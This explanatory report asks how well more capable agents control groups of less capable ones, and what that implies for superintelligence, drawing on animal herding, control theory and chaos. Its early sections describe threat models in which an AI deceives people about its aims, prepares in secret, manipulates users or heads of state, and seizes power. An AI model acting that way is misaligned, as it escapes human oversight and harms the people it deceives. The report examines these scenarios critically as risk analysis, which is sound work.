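# How well smarter agents control large groups of less capable ones, and what this implies for superintelligence

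## The dispute and the kinds of control

Humans plan, reason and build tools far better than any other animal, but how well they control other animals varies widely. One shepherd with a trained dog can move several hundred sheep through a gate, while cities have trapped and poisoned rats for generations without eliminating them. Engineers, zoologists, farmers, psychologists and historians have all worked on versions of the same problem, how reliably a more capable agent can steer many less capable ones. The problem is now part of the debate about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Some writers expect that such a system could steer humanity much as people steer animals, while others doubt it because people's record of controlling animals is mixed.

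In this report, a controller is an agent, or team of agents, that tries to bring about an outcome in a group. A target is a group member that the controller tries to influence.

### Cats, emus and a reply

In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb, *Superintelligence*, which includes three arguments for doubting that greater intelligence brings control. The talk, published on his site Idle Words, responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name. In the first argument, the physicist Stephen Hawking wants his cat to get into a carrier. Hawking can model the cat's behaviour and think of ways to persuade it, but if the cat doesn't want to go in, he can't make it, even if he has spent his whole career studying feline motivation. Cegłowski expected the complaint that he had picked a disabled man to make his point, and replied that a new AI would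 have no body. It would run on a server and have to talk to people to achieve its goals. He also doubted that a wide gap in intelligence makes the less intelligent creature easy to model, since people cannot think like a cat.

His second argument imagines Albert Einstein with the cat. Einstein could at least grab it, but he would then be relying on brute force rather than intelligence, and the cat might do rather well in the struggle. The third argument moves from individuals to organised groups. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to massacre emus and failed.

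Matthew Gray replied in January 2017 in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. On Hawking's cat, Gray wrote that an internet connection makes up for the lack of a body. Software can already trade shares, email subordinates and hire freelancers, so an AI could pay someone on an odd-job website to move the cat. On Einstein's cat, he pointed out that anyone with enough time could use operant conditioning (training by reward and punishment) instead of force. He put more weight on how people differ from cats. People cooperate and act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so they are easier than cats to persuade, hire or blackmail through text or speech alone.

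Gray responded to the emu example by arguing that "repeated encounters favor the more intelligent and adaptive party". One of his examples was rats, which people once fought with clubs and cats and now fight with traps, poison and birth control. People could probably also engineer a disease that killed every rat if they weren't worried about its other effects. His other example was a genetic modification that makes male mosquitoes father only sons, who in turn father only sons, until too few females remain to sustain the population.

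The point about rats depends on feedback, which means seeing the result of one action and using it to correct the next. Rat-catchers could fail for centuries and try again, but an AI that people switched off after its first failed attempt could not, so the argument is strongest for a controller that its targets cannot stop. The argument also concerns killing rats, and better poison has not let anyone direct where they go.

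Gray's point about persuasion has gained support since 2017. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes four experiments, with 18,978 conversations among 6,923 people, in which AI systems changed views on policy and charitable giving more reliably than human experts. The experts matched the systems only when the researchers artificially constrained the AI. These results show an advantage in persuasion, which is much weaker than control over what people do.

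The dispute has moved on to how whole societies respond. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, recounts a conversation with a friend who held that society, unlike a piece of software, notices a new exploit, adapts and pushes back. The author answered that if powerful figures in history could gain power over a nation, an AI could too, by picking human proxies and helping them. That reply assumes that a few successful rulers are evidence of how often such attempts succeed, and it leaves out everyone who tried and failed.

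### The claims about superintelligence

Bostrom's version of the claim comes from his book's chapter on "cognitive superpowers". Katja Grace's summary of the chapter for a reading group, *Superintelligence 8*, lists six: intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI would use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it wanted. Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with the social manipulation superpower could therefore manipulate people very well almost by definition, and the open question is whether any real system would reach that level. In the takeover Bostrom sketches, the AI uses manipulation as a means of gaining power. It hides its aims, prepares in secret, and then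 acts openly, perhaps by killing the humans at the outset.

Later writers differ over how many people an AI would have to influence. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) cites a 2018 argument by Kaj Sotala that manipulating a handful of people could be catastrophic if they were heads of state or held similar power. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, describe a slower route in which AI assistants manipulate their users, feed them biased information and take over more and more of their decisions until the assistants in effect run large corporations. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a superintelligence could find methods of manipulation as unfamiliar to people as the moves with which AI systems beat the best Go players. But they note that an AI would need people to act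 for it in the physical world until capable robots are common, and that each attempt at persuasion risks leaking part of the plan because some people are hard to persuade. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) considers the most extreme case, a future system that could reliably convince most humans of any viewpoint in a single conversation.

Some arguments that AI could take over don't depend on manipulation. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky separates the claim that a superintelligence could manipulate people from the claim that AI systems no smarter than humans could win once they rivalled humanity in numbers and resources.

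A further claim concerns how long control could last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years and plausibly trillions. The argument has three steps:

1. Digital storage with error correction could preserve a detailed record of an institution's values, or even whole minds that embody them, without loss.
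2. AI systems could carry out those values faithfully. Copies could test and supervise one another, and the institution could reset any copy whose goals had drifted.
3. An institution that already had uncontested military and economic dominance could use loyal AI systems for every essential task, so that no strike, mutiny or coup by human staff could bring it down.

The authors regard the first and third steps as solid and the second as less certain, because it requires solving the problem of giving AI systems the intended goals. They argue that such an institution is feasible, but don't estimate how likely anyone is to build one. The third step concerns how a regime that is already dominant could keep power, and barely addresses how a clever agent without power might get it.

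The institution would have to control a fairly narrow set of things. Finnveden and his co-authors name military capabilities, escape into space and possibly the spread of some ideas. They judge that replacing the whole population with loyal AI systems would go far beyond what stability requires. They add that a regime safe from revolution could still let its people change things by voting.

### Six outcomes under one word

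These writers are describing several different achievements, and "control" covers all of them. The table separates six, with a familiar animal case of each.

| Kind of control | What the controller achieves | Everyday example | What the controller does not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Kills or clears out the members of a group | Traps rid a kitchen of mice | How any living mouse behaves |
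| Exclusion from an area | Keeps targets out of one place | A fence keeps deer out of a vegetable garden | Everything the deer do elsewhere |
| Confinement | Limits what targets can do by physical barriers, with no need to change what they want | A tank holds goldfish | Where the fish swim inside it |
| Movement to a place | Brings targets to a chosen spot | A dog drives sheep into a pen | What the sheep do once the dog has left |
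| A single collective choice | Gets a group to settle on one option | Ducks on a pond all make for the bank where someone scatters bread | What they do when the bread runs out |
| Tight control | Directs what most members of a group do, most of the time, against their inclinations and for a long period | A ploughman with a team of oxen comes near it for the length of a working day | What the oxen do out of the yoke |

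Success at one kind of control is little evidence of success at the others. A household can kill all its mice without ever making a mouse do anything. A goldfish owner confines the fish completely but could not get them to swim in a line. In the example of Hawking's cat, a man who cannot get the cat into a carrier can still keep it in the flat for as long as he likes by having someone shut the door. Even within one kind of control, results depend heavily on the targets. Sheepdogs make use of cohesion, the tendency of group members to stay close to one another or to copy one another. Frightened sheep bunch together, but cats scatter, so a shepherd who switched from sheep to cats would do much worse despite being just as intelligent.

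Sorted this way, the arguments on both sides prove less than they seem to. Cegłowski's example of getting a cat into a carrier is about movement, and his emus are a case of failed removal. Gray's rats and mosquitoes are also cases of removal, so a reader they convince has reason to fear extermination, but not yet to expect close direction of people's lives. Hiring someone to move a cat is a bargain. The worker agrees because the pay suits them, and the employer overrides no one's inclinations. The cat example shouldn't reassure doubters either, since people who cannot direct cats can still confine or kill them. The lock-in argument mostly requires exclusion and confinement. The regime keeps its subjects away from weapons and from places beyond its reach, but may leave much of their conduct alone.

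Tight control of a whole population is therefore a stronger claim than most of the ones above. An AI that could talk nearly anyone into nearly anything would come close to it, though people don't always act on a changed opinion, and they talk to one another afterwards. The constant surveillance that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe could also support tight control if a regime used it to enforce detailed orders as well as to prevent revolt.

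### Five measures

Comparing a sheepdog trial with a poison campaign or a dictatorship requires common measures. The first is what was controlled, which determines which of the six kinds of control a case belongs to. The second is the success rate, counted over targets or attempts. Penning 95 of 100 sheep is a good result for a dog by most standards, but a poison that kills 95 of 100 rats leaves enough to breed.

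Effort per target matters because methods that work on one individual may not extend to a crowd. Someone can pay a helper to deal with one cat, but dealing with a million cats this way would take a million such errands. Computing power might make it practical to handle each target individually. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider assigning one AI to watch each person at all times. They note that in 2022 eight graphics processors, with combined computing power that probably equalled or exceeded that of a human brain, rented for about $10 an hour. The world then had enough such chips for only a few million watchers, but they expected supply to grow and prices to fall. Their figure covers only watching, and making a person do something may cost more.

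Duration is how long a result lasts and whether the controller must keep working to maintain it. The ducks disperse within minutes after the bread runs out, while a sound fence works for years with occasional repairs. Side effects, the fifth measure, include harm to bystanders, damage to the targets and resistance provoked by the attempt. A controller may reject a method entirely because of them, as with the engineered rat disease that Gray thinks is possible but nobody has released.

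### What "smarter" includes

Researchers still use the comparison between people and animals. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney of IBM Research have proposed a "Shepherd Test" to assess whether an AI can manipulate, nurture and use less intelligent agents as people do with animals. But shepherds rely on more than their own intelligence. They also have dogs that other people bred over many generations, fences, a market for wool, and a body of advice on sheep that no single shepherd could have worked out alone.

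The computer scientist Ernest Davis pressed this point against Bostrom in a review that Grace quotes. Bostrom had attributed humanity's enormous gain in power to a fairly small gain in brain size and complexity. Davis answered that the much larger gains earlier in evolution had no such effect, and asked whether a supercomputer might be to humans as an elephant is to a mouse. The forum essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* makes a similar observation about living species, noting that leopards kill chimpanzees even though chimpanzees are cleverer. Its author, who calls the essay "underinformed musings", finds no general pattern of smarter animals dominating less smart ones, and suspects a qualitative divide between humans and the rest. Several readers replied that culture explains the divide, because humans accumulate knowledge over generations and cooperate in large numbers. They argued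 that someone raised without any of that would have little power.

In human history, it is also hard to separate the effect of intelligence from other sources of power. *Precedents for the unprecedented*, an essay from January 2026, argues that a significantly smarter and better organised newcomer tends to take over, and cites the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and the Incas. By the essay's own account, however, Hernán Cortés had allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, and Francisco Pizarro arrived during a civil war, in a country that disease had already weakened. Both conquests can be explained without assuming that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they conquered. Dwarkesh Patel's *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026) distinguishes intelligence from power. It argues that power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get many people to work together,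 and that the most powerful politicians are not the best abstract thinkers.

Gray's partial answer is that tools are themselves a product of thought, since designing and aiming a rifle are both cognitive tasks. He also expects an AI to arrive with its own numbers and organisation, because it could copy itself onto new hardware and pass each new skill to every copy. If he is right, forecasters should look at what intelligence, tools and organisation achieve together, but they would still have to estimate whether and how soon an AI would have each of them. Gray says that before siding with Cegłowski he would have to give up several beliefs, including that more computational ability leads to more power when other things are equal. Other things are seldom equal in the evidence from farms, pest control and conquest. A direct test would give two controllers of different intelligence the same equipment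 and the same animals, and hardly any of the evidence comes from such tests.

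## What control theory and chaos theory rule out

Some limits apply to every controller, however intelligent, because they follow from counting, algebra or physics. Control theory, which studies how to steer a system by choosing its inputs, gives the minimum number of different responses a controller needs and the minimum number of network members it must influence directly. Chaos theory, which studies systems where tiny errors grow exponentially, shows that there is a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast such systems.

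### Requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety in his 1956 textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Variety is the number of different possibilities. Ashby treated regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes, with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response. The regulator sees the disturbance and then chooses a response. The law covers tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice, so a regulator that always gives the same response gets a different outcome for each disturbance.

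Suppose six pens, A to F, stand in a ring and a sheep starts in pen A. The sheep bolts forward zero to five pens, and the shepherd can turn it back zero, one or two. Each table cell shows the pen where the sheep ends up.

| Sheep bolts forward by | Shepherd does nothing | Turns it back one pen | Turns it back two pens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pens | **A** | F | E |
| 1 pen | B | **A** | F |
| 2 pens | C | B | **A** |
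| 3 pens | **D** | C | B |
| 4 pens | E | **D** | C |
| 5 pens | F | E | **D** |

The shepherd can return the sheep to pen A in the first three rows, but has to use a different column each time because A appears only once in each. No column has an A left for the fourth row, so a second outcome has to appear. The bold cells show the best possible result, two outcomes. In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes, so a controller with 10 responses facing 100 disturbances cannot hold the outcome to fewer than 10 values. A cleverer shepherd might pick the right cell more reliably, but the table contains no better ones. Ashby stressed that the law does not depend on experiment, so no invention can overturn it, although an invention could add a column to the table by giving the shepherd another response.

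The limit weakens when the surroundings absorb some of the disturbances, an effect that Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls buffering. If each outcome appears *k* times in every column, the minimum number of distinct outcomes falls to *r*/(*kc*). With 100 disturbances, 10 responses and *k* = 5, the minimum is two. A fence is an extreme case because it stops a sheep whichever way the animal runs, without any response from the shepherd.

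Coarse goals also need much less variety. Ashby allowed a regulator to accept a set of outcomes, as a body tolerates a range of temperatures. If each of 100 sheep independently picks the north or the south field every morning, the flock can arrange itself in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰. A shepherd who wants to be able to produce any one of those arrangements needs 2¹⁰⁰ possible instructions, or 100 bits of information a day. A shepherd who only wants at least half the flock in the north field can either leave the sheep where they are or make them all change fields, and that choice takes one bit. With a dog that can drive the whole flock north whatever the sheep chose, one response is enough.

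Ashby also showed that a regulator cannot remove more variety than its communication channels can carry. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a million bits of variety a day. The general's ten signallers can together deliver 576,000 bits a day, about a seventeenth of what complete regulation would require. By similar reasoning, Ashby put Hitler's control over Germany at "just 1 man-power, and no more", though he said the claim had yet to be tested. That figure treats Hitler as working alone. A dictator can also use the variety of a police force and a civil service as long as they obey, and may be satisfied with a coarse goal such as preventing open opposition. An AI running on many machines would be subject to the same law, but it could receive and send far more information than ten signallers.

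### Driver nodes in networks

A controller might not have to reach every target if the ones it reaches influence the rest. Liu, Slotine and Barabási, in *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), worked out how many members of a network an outsider must steer directly in order to control all of them. They call a network controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any starting state to any chosen final state in finite time. Their model is

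d**x**/d*t* = *A***x** + *B***u**

where **x** lists the states of the *N* members, or nodes. The matrix *A* records which nodes influence which others and how strongly, and *B* records which nodes receive the outside signals **u**. Driver nodes are a set of nodes that give full control of the network when each receives its own signal.

One signal may not be enough to control a leader and two followers. Suppose the leader's activity always pushes one follower twice as hard as the other. If both followers start at zero, their states stay in the ratio 2 to 1, so no signal to the leader can raise one while lowering the other.

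To count the drivers, Liu and his co-authors look for a maximum matching, the largest set of links in which no two share a starting node or an end node. Each node with none of these links pointing at it needs its own signal. If the matching contains *M* links, a network of *N* nodes needs *N* − *M* drivers, or one if that number is zero. In a chain of four nodes, all three links belong to the matching, so one driver at the top is enough. In a star with one leader and three followers, every link starts at the leader, so only one can belong to the matching and the star needs three drivers.

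The researchers found many drivers in gene networks and few in social networks. They had reasons to expect nearly the opposite, since gene networks exist to regulate cells and people think of social networks as resistant to control.

| Network | Nodes | Share of nodes needed as drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Trust between users of the review site Epinions | 75,888 | 54.9% |
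| Grassland food web | 88 | 52.3% |
| Mobile phone contacts | 36,595 | 20.4% |
| Neurons of a roundworm | 297 | 16.5% |
| Users of the news site Slashdot | 82,168 | 4.5% |
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% |

The manufacturing company, with 2,228 links among its 77 people, needs only one driver. Dense networks whose members have similar numbers of links need few drivers, while sparse networks with a few very well-connected members need many. Drivers tend not to be the best-connected members. Social networks vary a great deal, however, and on Epinions an outsider would have to steer more than half the users directly.

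These counts assume that a node keeps its state forever unless something acts on it, as *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks* (Cowan, Chastain and colleagues, 2012) pointed out. Most real networks violate this assumption. Neurons return to their baseline activity, for example, and molecules decay. Adding this behaviour to the model gives each node a link to itself. Those links form a complete matching, so the formula gives one driver for any network. Cowan and colleagues considered that result neither reasonable nor practical for real networks, and took it as a reason to distrust this way of counting. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) also notes that the single driving signal has to be connected to every node. Cowan and colleagues reduced this requirement to the smallest set of nodes from which influence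 can travel to all the others.

In a later review, *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, Liu and Barabási (2015) answered that self-links change the number of drivers a network needs only if they differ from node to node. If every node reverts to its baseline at the same rate, the network needs as many drivers as it would with no self-links. The number falls when the rates vary, because one signal can then separately steer nodes that would otherwise move together. Applying this to a company or a flock would require measuring how quickly each member returns to its own habits. In *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, Gates and Rocha (2016) used models of gene regulation in fruit flies, yeast and a flowering plant to test methods that estimate from the wiring alone how many variables a controller needs. The methods sometimes overestimated the number and sometimes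 underestimated it.

Reaching a state is also easier than staying there. Cowan and colleagues point out that a controllable system may drift away from its final state as soon as it arrives. Holding several quantities at chosen values takes at least as many independent inputs as there are quantities. In this model, holding 1,000 people at separately chosen values would take 1,000 independent signals, even if one signal could bring them there for a moment. Tight control has to last, so this requirement is more relevant to it than the driver count.

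### The effort that control takes

A controllable network may still take an impossible amount of effort to control. Engineers measure this effort as "control energy", the sum of the squared input signals over time, which in a social system needn't be physical energy. Liu and Barabási report that the energy needed to move a network in its hardest direction grows roughly as e^(*N*/*D*), where *N* is the number of nodes and *D* is the number of drivers. For 100 nodes, this factor is about 7 with 50 drivers, 22,000 with 10 drivers and 3 × 10⁴³ with one.

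If the formula held for the manufacturing company, with one driver for 77 people, the factor would be about 3 × 10³³. This estimate shows how effort grows but leaves out constants, and moving the company in some directions would take little effort. Still, it makes it very doubtful that one well-placed person could steer the company into whatever state an outsider chose.

A network can take less time and energy to control when its contacts come and go. In *The fundamental advantages of temporal networks* (2017), Li, Cornelius and colleagues compared changing networks with fixed ones built by adding the same contacts together. One dataset recorded face-to-face conversations among 113 people at a conference, with a fifth of them as drivers. The changing network became controllable after about 20 hours of contacts, while the fixed version needed more than two days' worth. In a network of 34 mobile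 devices, allowing for the changes cut the control energy by 274 orders of magnitude. The researchers compare this to sailing, since a controller can push when the links help move the system the way it wants and wait when they don't.

The size of that saving also indicates how unrealistic the figure for the fixed network was. The calculation finds the best signal for a known sequence of contacts, so a controller would need to know in advance who would meet whom to save as much. The energy results come only from the mobile devices and from artificial networks, because larger networks were too difficult to compute.

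### Pinball, forecasts and feedback

Jeffrey Heninger used pinball to show that chaos limits forecasts even for a controller with unlimited computing power. His calculation, published by the research group AI Impacts, concerns a ball bouncing between three disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between disks is 5 cm.

If the ball's path is off by a small distance *d*, the ball hits the disk, whose radius is *R*, at a slightly different point. The angle of the surface there differs by at least *d*/*R*, and the reflected path turns by twice as much. By the time the ball has crossed the gap *L* to the next disk, the error has grown to at least 2*Ld*/*R*, which is 5*d*, so each bounce multiplies the error by about five. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That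 is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one. A more careful launch would not help, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain when its position is fixed more precisely. Even improving the initial measurement 10,000-fold, from a micrometre to the width of an atom, adds fewer than six bounces to the forecast.

Feedback makes most of that forecast unnecessary. Suppose a machine can measure the ball's position to within 0.1 mm and correct its path after every second bounce. The error grows fivefold with each bounce, so it reaches 2.5 mm before the machine measures again and brings it back to 0.1 mm. The machine could keep the ball on course for thousands of bounces, provided it can reach the ball in time and its nudges add little error of their own. A machine that could act only after every fourth bounce would fail, because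 the error would exceed 6 cm by then. Heninger observes that professional players stay out of the chaotic part of the board altogether. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that send it back predictably.

People use feedback in the same way when they balance a stick on a palm. If the hand stays still, the lean of a metre-long stick grows about 23-fold in a second, so no one could keep it up by planning the hand's movements a minute ahead, but watching the stick and moving the hand in response works well. Ashby showed that this kind of regulation is never perfect, because the regulator can detect a disturbance only through its effects, as when a thermostat cannot act until the water has begun to cool. But small errors provide the information needed to prevent large ones, so the method works unless the first error is fatal.

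In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos sets provable limits on how good an AI can be at some skills, since intelligence is less useful for planning around a system that the controller cannot predict. Weather simulations, for example, become less accurate than historical averages after about 10 days. They accept that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable when individual events do not, though in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. They suggest more tentatively that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate.

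Chaos alone doesn't show that a superintelligence would fail to outmanoeuvre people. Chaos limits forecasting, but people still plan well enough to build dams and run airlines. To conclude that a superintelligence couldn't plan better than people do, we would also need to know that people have already found most of the predictable patterns in the world, which is very hard to establish. A capable agent can also change the system itself. For example, a double pendulum swings chaotically when left alone, but vibrating its base fast enough holds it upright.

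### Hayek's argument about planning

In a 1964 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek, an opponent of state planning, argued that in a sufficiently complex system of interacting parts, it is impossible to work out why events happened or what will happen next. The Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein has revived this argument in a working paper, in response to scholars who think AI could give central planners the information that earlier planners lacked. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* summarises the paper.

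Sunstein's main evidence is a 2017 challenge in which 160 teams used machine learning to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents. The teams had years of detailed data, but by his account their models did only slightly better than chance. Although those models were much weaker than current ones, Sunstein thinks better models would still lack the necessary data. For instance, whether two people fall in love may depend on their childhood experiences and that morning's weather. It is similarly hard to foresee which songs will become hits in experimental markets. He concedes that AI can sometimes forecast more accurately than people, and that it might give reliable probability ranges that narrow as it improves.

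Sunstein's case against forecasting individual lives is strong, but a controller can often do without such forecasts. His example of something AI cannot predict is a coin flip, yet anyone who wants heads can turn the coin over after it lands. A planner who wants enough bread in the shops can order more baking when the shelves start to empty, without knowing who will buy it. Restricting people also makes them more predictable. It is much easier to forecast where a prisoner will be next Tuesday afternoon than where a free person will be. Hayek's argument has more force against a planner who wants to decide what each person makes and buys, because that requires detailed, current knowledge of everyone.

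### Where living groups break the assumptions

All of these proofs concern demanding goals, such as holding an outcome constant, reaching every possible state or forecasting each event. They don't rule out less exact goals, like keeping a flock off a road. Their assumptions also fit animals and people badly, in ways that sometimes help the controller and sometimes hinder it.

Ashby's table is fixed, but an animal that learns to avoid a trap changes it. The same response then produces a different outcome, and the controller has to find out which cells have changed. The network models assume that twice the push has twice the effect, while a grazing animal may ignore a person at 50 metres and bolt at 20. Liu and Barabási acknowledge that most real systems are nonlinear and that no complete general test of controllability exists for them. A linear approximation can also be wrong about whether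 a system is controllable. For a front-wheel-drive car near a standstill with its wheels straight, the approximation implies that the car cannot turn or move sideways, although drivers park in tight spaces by going back and forth.

Cohesion makes a group easier to control. The 100 sheep in the two-field example needed 100 bits of instructions because each could move independently. If frightened sheep stay in one tight bunch, the shepherd mostly has to control the bunch's position and direction, which a few numbers can describe however many sheep are in it. This advantage disappears when the group splits, and herding researchers have studied how many herders are then needed as the number of targets grows.

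## Herding models tested against sheep and dogs

A single sheepdog can herd 80 or more sheep, but for years computer models of herding usually needed several shepherds once a flock passed about 40. In many of these models, programmers had scripted the shepherd to weave from side to side behind the flock. In *Solving the shepherding problem*, Strömbom, Mann and colleagues (2014) instead gave the shepherd a rule based on how far the sheep had spread out, and compared the results with GPS tracks of a real dog and flock.

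### Collecting and driving

In this model, the sheep start at random positions in one quarter of a square field 150 metres wide, and a dog has to bring them to the opposite corner. A sheep more than 65 metres from the dog grazes, so it mostly stands still. When the dog is closer, the sheep chooses its direction by adding five influences, each an arrow one unit long multiplied by a weight.

| Influence on the sheep | Weight |
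|---|---|
| Away from other sheep within 2 metres | 2 |
| Towards the centre of its *n* nearest neighbours | 1.05 |
| Directly away from the dog | 1 |
| Onwards in its previous direction | 0.5 |
| In a random direction | 0.3 |

The sheep then moves one metre in the combined direction. If the dog is due south of a sheep, the sheep's neighbours are due east and nothing else affects it, the sheep moves almost exactly north-east, away from the dog and closer to the flock. The researchers made the pull of the neighbours slightly stronger than the push of the dog because real sheep tend to bunch together when a dog appears.

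The dog covers 1.5 metres in each time step, so it is half as fast again as the sheep. It follows three rules:

1. If any sheep is within 6 metres, the dog stands still. The researchers' own sheepdog rarely went close to the flock, because doing so splits it.
2. Otherwise, if every sheep is within 2*N*^(2/3) metres of the flock's centre, where *N* is the number of sheep, the dog heads for a point behind the flock and drives it towards the target. For 100 sheep, this distance is about 43 metres.
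3. If at least one sheep is further out than that, the dog heads for a point just behind the furthest one and pushes it back towards the centre. This is collecting.

As the flock moves off, sheep on one side begin to drift away. While the dog goes to collect them, others may start drifting away on the opposite side. The dog therefore weaves from side to side, although no rule specifies this movement.

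The dog's success depended on *n*, the number of neighbours each sheep responded to. The researchers ran 50 simulations for each combination of *n* and flock size, stopping each one after 8,000 steps at most. The dog always succeeded when each sheep responded to at least about 53% of the flock. With fewer neighbours, flocks of more than 30 were likely to split into stable subgroups, and success eventually became rare.

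Only the sheep differed between these runs. The dog always had the same rules, speed and information, so whether it could herd the sheep depended on how cohesive they were. The dog threatens one edge of the flock, and the rest follow because the sheep are attracted to one another. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) describes herding as layered control, in which a handler gives the dog a short command, the dog works out where to stand, and the sheep pass the effect on to one another.

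### Tests with real flocks

The GPS data came from 46 merino sheep and a trained Australian Kelpie in South Australia. In three trials on separate days, a handler told the dog to "bring them home" and gave it little further guidance. Scientific American's *Lambs on the Lam Suggest Selfishness Motivates Herd Behavior* reports that the sheep ran towards the centre of the flock as the dog approached, jostling for position. Biologists call this a selfish herd, because each animal reduces its own danger by putting others between itself and the predator. The sheep bunch together as a result, which helps the dog even though none of them is trying to cooperate with it.

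Strömbom and colleagues adjusted the simulation to resemble these animals. The real and simulated dogs were both most often about 10 metres from the flock's centre, and they split their time between collecting and driving in similar proportions. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one dog, one flock and three trials, and the researchers did not test rival algorithms on the same tracks. They also had to assume that each sheep responds to about half the flock, while in many other flocking models each animal responds to only a few neighbours.

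Other recordings support parts of the model. *Sequential Analysis of Livestock Herding Dog and Sheep Interactions* describes yard trials in which single sheep broke away from the flock more than three times a minute on average. This was the most frequent behaviour recorded, which suggests that collecting stragglers is a large part of a dog's work. The simulated sheep are interchangeable, but when Jadhav, Pasqua and colleagues (2024) tagged a dog and 14 real sheep for *Collective responses of flocking sheep to a herding dog*, they found a hierarchy in how changes of direction spread through the flock.

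A dog behind a very large flock cannot see all of it, so Strömbom and colleagues also tried a local version of their algorithm. The dog worked on only the 20 nearest sheep at a time, and each sheep responded to only its 20 nearest neighbours. At first the dog could get stuck in the middle of several subgroups, pulled equally towards all of them. The researchers reduced this problem by giving it a 90-degree blind zone behind it. The dog then brought in all 201 sheep in 56 of 100 runs. When it failed, it was typically stuck between two or more subgroups.

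With 200 sheep, the dog brought in about 80% of the flock on average, which is higher than its rate of successful runs because even failed runs usually delivered most of the sheep. The fastest runs took about 20*N* + 630 steps for *N* sheep, or 4,630 steps for 200, so doubling a large flock nearly doubled the time.

Van Havermaet, Simoens and colleagues (2023), in *Steering herds away from dangers in dynamic environments*, found that teams of herders also depend on the herd staying together. In their simulations, robots surrounded a school of guppies and steered it away from dangers that the robots could detect only at close range. Two neighbouring robots could stop fish from passing between them if the gap was less than twice the distance at which a fish flees from a robot. The researchers tried four models of how fish respond to one another, and the robots always succeeded as long as there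 were enough robots and the school stayed together.

### Targets that do not stay together

Many things that engineers would like to herd, such as bacteria or drifting pollution, don't tend to bunch together. In *Shepherding control and herdability in complex multiagent systems*, Lama and di Bernardo (2024) asked how many herders such targets would require. Their targets wander at random and ignore one another. A target flees from any herder within 2.5 units, and its speed rises linearly as the herder approaches, from zero at 2.5 units to 4.5 at one unit and almost 7.5 at the closest range. The herders can reach a speed of 8.

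The targets start scattered over a disc of radius *R*, and the herders have to bring them to the goal, a smaller disc in the middle. Each herder looks for targets within its sensing radius, *ξ*. If it can also see other herders, it considers only targets closer to itself than to them. From these it picks the one furthest from the goal, moves just behind it and pushes it inwards. A herder with no target in sight heads for the goal. The herders never exchange plans, but the distance rule usually keeps neighbours from chasing the same target.

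Lama and di Bernardo use the term herdability for whether a given number of herders can bring a set fraction of the targets, such as 99%, to the goal in finite time. When the herders could see the whole field, the number needed grew as the square root of the number of targets. For example, if 10 herders were enough for 100 targets, about 100 herders would be enough for 10,000, and each would account for about 100 targets instead of 10.

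The researchers explain this with a rough geometric argument. The targets fill an area, while the herders spread out along its edge and push inwards. At the same spacing, four times as many targets cover four times the area, but the edge is only twice as long. Herders can therefore still manage a large group of targets that don't stay together, as long as they can surround the group and find every target in it.

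Finding every target is harder when herders can see only nearby ones. Lama and di Bernardo explain this with a "herdability graph", in which each target is a dot and a line joins any two dots no farther apart than the sensing radius. A herder that has found one target can follow the lines from target to target until it reaches the outermost ones. If the targets are too sparse, the graph splits into separate groups, and herders near one group may never find the others.

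The change happens fairly abruptly as the number of targets rises. The researchers estimated that most of the graph becomes connected once there are about 4.60(*R*/*ξ*)² targets. They compared this estimate with simulations in which the herders had to deliver 99% of the targets. The table shows the results for a sensing radius of 10.

| Radius of the starting disc | Estimated threshold | Threshold in simulations |
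|---|---|---|
| 50 | 115 targets | 121 targets |
| 100 | 460 | 484 |
| 200 | 1,840 | 2,025 |
| 400 | 7,360 | 6,889 |

When the number of targets was above the threshold, the square-root rule also held for short-sighted herders. Below the threshold, the task required more herders, so removing targets could make it harder. In the smallest field, 100 targets are slightly too few for the rule to apply. In the largest, 10,000 are enough, but by the estimate they would be too few in a field of radius 500. Requiring the herders to deliver only 90% of the targets lowered the threshold in the smallest field from 121 to 64.

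The targets' random movement can help the herders find strays. When the targets wandered more, the threshold fell, because targets that had been out of reach drifted close enough to others to form new links. The researchers also tried a finite field in which anything leaving on one side reappeared on the other. On an open plane, the herders would have permanently lost the targets they missed, but here those targets wandered back towards the goal, so the herders eventually caught every target, even below the threshold.

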